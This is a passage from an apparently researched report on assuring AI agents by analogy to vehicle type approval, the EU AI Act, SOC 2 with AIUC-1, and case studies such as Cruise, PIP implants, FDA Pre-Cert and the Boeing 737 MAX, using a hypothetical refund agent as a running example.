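In a hypothetical set of 10,000 false claims, 400 include a forged photograph good enough to fool both the agent and the staff. The agent and the staff each also miss 100 of the other 9,600 claims, for unrelated reasons. Each therefore misses 500 claims, or 5 per cent, but about 401 claims get past both, compared with the 25 expected from multiplying the two miss rates.

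A second control adds nothing if it always succeeds or fails together with the first. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor decides whether two steps succeed. If that factor is present with probability r, both steps succeed with probability r, rather than the r² expected if they were independent. Much the same happens when an approver reads only the agent's summary of a claim.

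The assessor should therefore send false claims through both controls and count how many pass both. Supporting a bound of 0.25 per cent this way takes about 1,200 independent false claims, with none passing both controls. The retailer can also make the controls less alike, for example by having the payment service limit refunds without considering the photograph.

### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the same formula to estimate how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, the vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

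If deaths did occur and researchers wanted to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Demonstrating an acceptable rate of injuries would take only a few million failure-free miles, because injuries are much more common. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars went on sale.

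In a discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count unless the developer can show that it doesn't affect safety. Changing RefundDesk's model has the same effect on tests of its judgement.

Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road tests with accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. The robotaxi company Waymo (2023) has since cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests alongside its driving record. It uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready and later checks that judgement against crash data.

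By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. But it drove those miles while carrying passengers, so they could not have supported the original decision to put the cars on the road. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

Waymo therefore also compares more common outcomes. Its figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, after adjustment for where the cars drive. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that Waymo's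 cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. Quartz (2026) reports one limit noted by analysts, that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand.

### Where design has to carry the claim

Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent tests, all passed, would barely shift the odds towards safety for failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test set, say openly that it cannot certify safety, and identify the other evidence they rely on.

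Mathematical proof is one source of such evidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about three billion clean runs to show by sampling that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. If engineers can prove that the program is safe for all but 1 per cent of its inputs, the tester has to sample only that 1 per cent and needs about 30 million runs. If the proof leaves less than one input in a billion uncovered, no sampling is necessary.

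Nobody can prove that RefundDesk will judge every customer correctly, but engineers may be able to prove that the payment service refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £100,000. To enforce that limit, the service only needs to compare two numbers. The proof would have to cover simultaneous payments and retries like those that caused the earlier fault, and an assessor would still have to check that the live service runs the same code that the engineers proved correct.

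The 900 clean tests support the claim that ordinary losses would be at most £33,300 a month, even if all 333 possible mistakes were wrong payments at the £100 limit. If that claim is false, perhaps because fraudsters found a method that no tester tried, the daily cap still limits each day's loss. But the agent could lose about £3 million if nobody responded for a month, so the retailer also needs the alert and the stop function.

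Statistics cannot determine which losses are acceptable. A failure rate counts a £5 mistake and a £100 mistake equally, and it does not reflect who bears the cost. Somebody has to set the tolerable loss before testing begins, or the developer may be tempted to choose whatever figure the tests support.

A refund cap does not protect customers whose valid claims the agent rejects, so the retailer needs a separate bound on wrongful rejections. If staff review 3,000 randomly chosen rejections and find no mistake, at most about 0.1 per cent of rejections are wrong. The retailer can also let any customer ask for a person to review a rejection, which gives customers with valid claims a way to recover their money.

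## Regimes that assess both developer and product

Regulators have to decide whether to allow an automated vehicle on the road long before it has driven far enough to show how often it kills people, so they assess the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The EU has done so since 2022, and a similar United Nations (UN) regulation should take effect in early 2027. The EU's AI Act requires outsiders to assess both the developer and the product for a small group of AI systems. Since October 2026, American accountants have offered a combination of developer and product assessments for software agents such as RefundDesk.

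### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

Type approval is a public authority's decision that a model of vehicle meets the legal requirements for sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the requirements for automated driving systems in vehicles that need no driver. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and self-parking cars. At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began lifting that limit with self-parking cars, which move very slowly.

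A national authority, often with the help of a testing organisation, examines four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it concerns | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | The manufacturer | Audits the processes and issues a certificate for up to three years |
| Safety concept | The design of the driving system | Checks the manufacturer's analysis and argument |
| Track and road tests | The vehicle's behaviour | Conducts or witnesses a minimum set of tests |
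| In-service reports | Vehicles in use | Receives prompt notice of serious events and a yearly report |

The authority cannot approve the vehicle unless the manufacturer holds a valid certificate for its safety management system. But the certificate alone does not allow the manufacturer to sell anything.

### The manufacturer's certificate

The auditors check that the manufacturer has effective processes for managing safety throughout the system's life, and that staff follow them. These processes cover design, testing, failure tracking and the decision to release a new version. The manufacturer must also arrange independent internal audits, for example every two years.

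Much of this resembles an audit to ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission asks for more specialised auditors, who must be competent to assess against two vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers dangers that arise when a part fails, and ISO/PAS 21448 covers those that arise when every part works but the system misjudges the situation, for example by mistaking a white lorry for the sky.

Product approval also depends on the manufacturer's certificate. If the authority finds major failings and the manufacturer doesn't address them immediately, the authority must withdraw the certificate. Withdrawal triggers a review of every vehicle type approval that relied on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw those approvals too. A developer that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate faces no such automatic review of its products. A scheme for software agents could copy this rule by requiring the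 certifier to review the product certificate whenever the developer's certificate lapses.

In 2022 the manufacturer had to make sure its suppliers met most of the same requirements. The European Commission has since extended this duty to cover any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the driving system, including service providers. An equivalent rule for RefundDesk would include the company that rents out the model and perhaps the retailer. A small developer would probably struggle to get a frontier company to agree to it, so the scheme owner would have to decide what to accept instead.

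### The argument that the vehicle is safe

The safety concept serves as a safety case. It describes the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, whether or not something fails. The manufacturer must analyse hazards such as faulty sensors, misuse by passengers, cyberattacks, poor maintenance and lost connections. It can keep the most sensitive analysis on its own premises, but must let the authority inspect it there.

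The authority makes spot checks, rather than repeating the whole analysis, to establish that the argument is logical and that engineers built what the documents describe. It also checks that the manufacturer tested enough situations and completed the tests properly.

According to the European Commission, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Comparing each scenario prevents good performance in one from hiding bad performance in another. A driverless van might be safer than a human driver on average because it never speeds, yet be worse at detecting children between parked cars.

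The regulation suggests an indicative overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, which would take 1,500 vehicles driving day and night about 2.3 years. The manufacturer can't do this before its first sale, so it has to base its safety argument on simulations, scenario tests and accident data.

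Simulation can cover far more situations than a test track, but its results are useful only if it is realistic. The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical ones, estimate the uncertainty, and show that the people who run the simulations are competent. The authority may run its own physical tests to check the simulator, and it cannot approve a vehicle on simulations alone.

### Track and road tests

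The authority chooses the test conditions, such as the vehicle's speed, the type of obstacle and the curve of the road, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the vehicle for one known test. The minimum set of tests includes keeping in lane, changing lanes, handling junctions, obeying traffic rules and avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, where relevant to the vehicle's operating envelope.

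The European Commission sets numerical thresholds for some requirements, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. In town and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

For a vehicle or cyclist that cuts in, the regulation bases the limit on the physics of braking. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, an automated car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to lose that speed, a distance it would cover in 1.16 seconds without braking. The regulation adds 0.25 seconds for the brakes to start and build up force, so the car must avoid a collision whenever it has more than 1.41 seconds before impact, provided the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

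Testers also simulate faults by feeding false signals to individual components, then compare the vehicle's reaction with the manufacturer's hazard analysis. Of the product tests, this one gives the most direct evidence about the developer. If the vehicle should stop safely when a camera fails, according to the analysis, but it keeps driving, both the vehicle and the analysis are faulty. The authority then has reason to doubt the rest of the analysis, including the parts it did not plan to test.

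The tests would be weak evidence on their own. The lane-keeping test, for example, need only last five minutes. The tests are useful mainly for checking the manufacturer's much larger body of results, so their value depends heavily on whether the authority picks cases likely to reveal problems.

### Reports from the road

After the vehicles go on sale, each one has to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures. The record includes the time, the place and the software version, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation. These records support three kinds of report under the rules of the European Commission:

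- **Without delay:** collisions with the driving system engaged in which someone needs medical help, an airbag opens, or the damage exceeds a threshold.
- **Within one month:** problems that the manufacturer needs to remedy, including driving outside the approved conditions and failing to come to a safe stop when necessary.
- **Every year:** a wider range of events, as rates per hour or per kilometre.

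In the yearly report, the manufacturer must show that the vehicles are performing consistently with the assessment made before sale. This can expose a false assumption before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the manufacturer assumed in its safety concept that a fault would make each van call a remote operator once every 100,000 kilometres. If the vans are calling five times as often, the operators may be too busy to respond in time. The manufacturer would have to explain the difference and probably hire more operators or fix the fault.

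The manufacturer collects the data and writes the report. Authorities can ask for the supporting data, but asking helps only if they suspect something is missing.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the texts contain identical rules but fall under separate international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement, is more powerful because a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further controls.

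Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Blocking the regulation would require objections from more than a fifth of them, or at least 13. That is unlikely, since those who took part in the June vote were unanimous. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month after the vote.

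The United States, China and Canada are parties only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to start the process of adopting the rules at home but may decline if it gives written reasons. In May, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary on a law firm's blog.

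The UN rules use the same four kinds of evidence as the EU's, with an explicit safety case. They also apply to cars that drive themselves in some conditions, such as on a motorway, and then hand control back to a person. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than using the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless driving.

The largest difference is in the role of tests. At a UN meeting in March, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations. This approach lets authorities assess designs that the rule-makers did not foresee. It also leaves more to judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same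 safety case. With mutual recognition, a manufacturer might apply to the more lenient one.

### Gaps that the UN's experts are already discussing

Officials began to consider amendments in October, before the regulation was in force. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists their proposals, several of which concern problems similar to those in certifying software agents.

The European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. It also suggests that countries recognise each other's certificates for management systems. Finally, it suggests that the rules state how a finding from vehicles on the road should lead to a correction and a review of the approval, which the current text apparently leaves too vague.

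Britain has found that some requirements in the UN text have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions have no matching requirement. It is also considering whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, which would let a supplier sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating every audit. But the supplier and the carmaker might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility after a crash could be unclear. RefundDesk's developer and its model provider have the same difficulty. Britain suggests, among other options, that the companies share the management-system requirements and test the driving system in the finished vehicle. This approach would also suit a software agent.

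Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. After a crash, investigators may be unable to determine why such a model made a decision or reproduce that decision. The hazard analysis is also harder, because engineers can't trace a failure from one component to the next.

The Commission is also studying whether near misses and risky driving could give earlier warning than crashes. It tested possible indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front ranked a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. RefundDesk's refused payment requests could also give early warning, since they may become more frequent before any money is lost.

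### UL 4600 and the audits of Waymo

A manufacturer writing a safety case can get more detailed guidance from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It lists subjects the safety case should address, such as how the vehicle perceives its surroundings, what happens during maintenance, and how people might misuse it. It also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case and for measures that show whether its claims remain true in use.

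Under UL 4600, an assessor checks that the argument in a safety case covers the right subjects and is supported by evidence. The standard does not set a minimum level of safety or specify tests that the vehicle must pass, so the manufacturer chooses the level of risk unless a regulator has set one. This approach is useful and would transfer well to software agents, but a buyer needs to read the safety case's main claim as well as the assessor's conclusion.

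An outside assessment can be much narrower, as Waymo's audits show. In 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited two of its programmes. In the first, remote assistance, staff respond to cars' requests for guidance. The second trains police, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with Waymo's cars.

Both matter to safety. A car that blocks a fire engine can do serious harm without hitting anyone, and a test of the driving software alone would reveal little about how well remote staff give advice. But neither audit measured how well the cars drive, though someone who heard only that TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo could easily assume they did. The company's crash record is much better evidence of how well the cars drive.

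### British duties on the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company answerable for each vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of meeting its obligations. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the company must make sure it continues to do so after authorisation. The government must write its safety principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

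If nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator and the authorised company can be different businesses. Their responsibilities are divided more clearly than those of RefundDesk's developer and the retailer, who have to settle theirs by contract.

The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. A senior person the company has nominated can be personally liable, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

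### Why regulators judged Cruise's candour

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, showed why such an offence might be necessary. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had intended to play the full video instead of describing what happened, but that a poor internet connection may have stopped officials from seeing all of it. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. The lawyers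 did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators, but criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to officials.

On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation, which is a finding about the product, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which is a finding about the company. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that made them pull over. A software update could fix part of the safety problem, but not the misrepresentation.

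In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In an agreement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Candour matters this much because a regulator learns about most events from the company. Omitting one detail about a crash leaves only a small gap in the evidence, but the company may have left out others, which makes every earlier report less reliable. Tests are still necessary because an honest company can make a dangerous car.

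A certifier can check for candour in advance by choosing a few incidents it knows about from police reports, customers' complaints or the card processor's statement, and comparing them with what the company reported. If RefundDesk's developer describes a double payment as "a brief delay in processing", the certifier has evidence of poor candour that the payment service's code would not show. The scheme's rules should also require the original records along with the company's summary, since the summary is where embarrassing details are most likely to be left out.

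### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

The AI Act mostly leaves automated vehicles to the type-approval rules. For other high-risk systems, it requires the provider, usually the developer, to have a quality management system and to draw up technical documentation for each product. The assessment therefore always covers both the developer and the product, but the provider often carries it out alone.

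Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and does not have to show any of this to an outsider first.

Annex VII assigns the assessment to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system, periodically checks that the provider maintains it, and separately examines the technical documentation of each system. It can see the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the model itself only when other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. The provider also needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect compliance or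 the system's intended purpose.

The type of system determines the procedure:

| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Notified body |
| Systems in the Act's other listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit | Internal control |
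| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The existing procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added |

For a company that sells face recognition to stadiums, the notified body's two examinations support each other. The documentation might report that the system wrongly matches one visitor in 10,000 at a particular setting. The audit of the company can establish who is allowed to change that setting and whether they repeat the tests when they do. Without that audit, the reported error rate might be for a setting the company no longer uses.

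In Schnurr's example, the system that ranks job applicants is high-risk but needs only internal control. Usually no independent body has approved it before use, though a rejected applicant might assume one had. Authorities can still investigate afterwards. The provider can also pay for an outside assessment, but a voluntary certificate does not replace the declaration the Act requires.

### prEN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

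The European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18286 to help providers meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The draft follows the Act's list of what the system must include. Providers need a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design, testing and data, a way to monitor products after sale, and a process for reporting serious incidents. They must also decide which managers are accountable.

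ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the EU AI Act but lets developers choose their own risk criteria. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not the developer would have accepted them, so a developer could meet the standard and still breach the Act.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not confer conformity, partly because a provider is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not such a standard. The certificate can save some work, because the provider can reuse its records of training, internal audits and supplier checks, but somebody still has to compare them with the Act's requirements one by one.

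Even once finished and published, prEN 18286 would support a presumption of conformity only for the quality management system. The requirements for accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and similar matters apply to the product and need their own standards. Adopting prEN 18286 alone therefore wouldn't let a provider of biometric systems avoid assessment by a notified body.

The amendments of July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Obligations for systems in the listed areas, including biometrics and hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

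### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC comes closest to a combined scheme for the refund agent. Its owners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, whose firm sells such assurance, calls it promising but warns that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results.

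For RefundDesk's developer, the work would divide like this:

| Who | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accountants | Examine the developer's controls over security and any other SOC 2 subjects it selects | A SOC 2 report |
| AIUC | Tests the agent before certification and at least every three months afterwards | Test reports |
| An auditor accredited by AIUC | Judges the agent and its controls against AIUC-1 | A finding on conformity |
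| AIUC | Reviews the assessment | An AIUC-1 certificate |

An accountancy firm accredited by AIUC could do both the SOC 2 examination and the AIUC-1 audit, which would make it easier to trace a problem in the agent back to the company. If AIUC's testers found that RefundDesk pays twice when the payment service is slow, the firm could check the release records to see who approved that version and whether anyone had tested for retries. If nobody had, the same gap in testing may affect the developer's other products.

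Two assessments bought together are not necessarily connected in this way. The SOC 2 report could cover the developer's hosting service while the AIUC-1 certificate covers the agent, leaving the payment service out of both. They could also cover different periods. A buyer should compare the two scope statements and ask whether a serious failure in a quarterly test would appear in the SOC 2 report, and whether a bad exception in that report would lead AIUC to review the certificate. Under EU vehicle law, by comparison, the vehicle's approval is reopened when the manufacturer loses its certificate.

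The two assessments leave some risks uncovered even if their scopes match. Neither would normally test whether this retailer has kept its refund limits within the certified range, or whether its staff read claims before approving them. Neither examines how the frontier developer trained the model or uses it internally, or sets the largest loss the retailer should accept or an acceptable rate of wrongly rejected claims for its customers. Calling the offering "comprehensive" therefore overstates its coverage, although it covers considerably more than either assessment alone.

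## Cases where one level of assessment stood in for the other

Buyers often get only half of a combined assessment, and four well-documented cases help show how much the missing half can matter. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved a French implant maker's quality system and design without testing the implants it sold. The FDA tried appraising software companies so that it could review their products less. America's aviation regulator let Boeing's own staff approve most of the 737 MAX. Volkswagen had the opposite problem. Regulators tested its diesel cars, but in laboratory conditions that the cars' software could detect.

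### PIP's approved gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body. It chose TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine their design. It studied PIP's design file, which listed a silicone gel made by NuSil, and issued a certificate in March 2004. By then PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel for more than a year.

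TÜV Rheinland had therefore assessed the company and the product's documentation, but had not checked that the implants leaving the factory matched that documentation. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never had an implant examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

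The French health products agency inspected PIP in March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, and a French court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud. Because PIP had no money, patients sued the certifier.

### What the courts expected of the certifier

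Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a notified body had to examine such records.

The court held that EU law imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. However, a notified body had to be alert and, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017).

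The French courts then had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had had such evidence. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court found no fault in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held it liable in a related case. The court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that it admitted claims from 13,456 women, with a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety. It rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents did not show that they had received the certified model.

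The strongest evidence came from PIP's purchasing records, which showed that the company bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but had not falsified the records for NuSil. TÜV Rheinland's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

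TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP made several kinds of implant and bought many materials. An auditor would have had to separate the relevant orders and allow for existing stocks and cancellations. TÜV Rheinland also said that reported ruptures had stayed in line with those of other manufacturers until late 2009. The first point would be persuasive if purchases had been a little low, but they were zero for a whole year. The second is more worrying for anyone who plans to rely on incident reports, because there was little warning of a problem for seven years.

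The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. It sent the question of damages to another appeal court because the Aix judges had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, which was before the fraud began.

### Surprise visits, and a proposal to limit them

In September 2013, the European Commission told notified bodies to change their methods, in a package that EUbusiness (2013) linked to the PIP scandal. Its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) asks for an unannounced audit at least once every three years, by two or more auditors. They should take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, and check it against the approved design. The recommendation also includes a check that would have caught PIP, which is to compare the quantity of raw material bought with the number of finished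 products wherever someone could swap the material.

The recommendation created no new legal duties. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed limiting unannounced audits to "for-cause" ones, according to *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Osborne Clarke adds that the Commission could set detailed rules for these audits and for sample tests. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

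Manufacturers have reasonable complaints about the cost of the current system, but an audit for cause depends on somebody noticing a reason to hold one. At PIP, the auditors had checked records that contained such a reason and did not act on it. Routine surprise visits protect patients from that kind of mistake as well as from fraud.

A developer of AI agents could commit much the same fraud as PIP by replacing an approved component with a cheaper one. Suppose the model provider's invoices cover enough use of the certified model for only 10,000 of RefundDesk's 100,000 monthly requests. Some other model must be handling the rest. An auditor could find this by comparing the number of requests with the usage on the invoices, which come from outside the developer.

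Surprise visits would probably work less well for software, because a developer could switch back to the certified model in seconds, while PIP's staff needed notice to hide the gel. A certifier of agents should therefore put more effort into continuous records and comparisons with suppliers' data than into surprise visits.

### The FDA's attempt to review companies first

In July 2017, the FDA began a pilot programme called Pre-Cert for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms. Developers update such software much more often than manufacturers redesign a pacemaker, and the agency thought its rules, which date from 1976, were poorly suited to such frequent changes. It proposed to assess the developer first. A developer that showed a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a shorter review of each product, and the FDA would monitor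 how the products performed in use.

More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get permission from the White House budget office before asking ten or more organisations for the same information.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the pilot's final report, describes an "excellence appraisal" in which FDA staff examined twelve aspects of a company, including its leadership, risk management, testing and control of changes. They spoke to engineers, clinical staff and customer service teams, and collected measures such as complaints, defects and how often the company had to withdraw a release. They found these measures more informative than written procedures alone.

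The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. It first took applications it had already reviewed and substituted information from an appraisal for some of the usual documents. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report. Summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The published summary of an AI developer's management-system audit may well do the same for buyers.

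In the second test, volunteers submitted new products through the normal route while FDA staff assembled a "mock" application based on the appraisal and a shorter review. The staff compared the two, but the mock application could not affect the decision.

The FDA concluded that it could consider information about a company's development process once and use it for several products. But an appraisal of the company could not replace review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Such reviews were particularly valuable for new or high-risk products. The agency could not yet even identify which low-risk devices it could safely accept based on an appraisal alone.

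### Why Pre-Cert needed a new law

The pilot could use only the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no approved equivalent. When the FDA approves a device this way, it also sets rules for every later device of the same kind. Rules designed for a company the FDA had appraised would therefore have applied to competitors it had never appraised. The pilot also had few products to test because it was limited to nine companies and one route.

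The FDA could not make participants provide more than the law already required. They volunteered much more, but in different forms that were hard to compare. The agency concluded that its plan was impractical under existing law and that Congress would have to create a new system. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that at least one industry group had argued during the pilot that the FDA needed Congress's approval. Congress has since given the FDA explicit authority over change plans agreed in advance, but has not created a precertification system for companies.

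In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, acknowledges that the pilot made little impression but argues that Congress should support another attempt. The pilot didn't settle whether the idea works, because the FDA deliberately began the appraisals without fixed criteria and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. A second pilot with fixed criteria and more products could give a clearer answer.

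Of the four cases, Pre-Cert is the closest to certifying AI agents, because the software changed often and the assessor wanted to avoid repeating work. The FDA also tried company appraisal under favourable conditions, with a small group of willing volunteers. A certifier could divide the work for RefundDesk's developer as the FDA did, examining staff training, release approvals and incident handling once for all twelve products, then testing separately whether each agent makes sound decisions and resists attack.

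### Boeing's delegated approvals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design. It does not have enough engineers to check every detail, so the law lets it authorise a unit inside the manufacturer to make many of the findings on its behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. According to the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

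The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The original design moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided what training pilots needed said they were unaware of it.

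MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. It could act again after the pilots had corrected it, and the 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement but not to the total. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators found that Boeing had told the FAA too little. In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

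A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

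### Reforms to the product and the company

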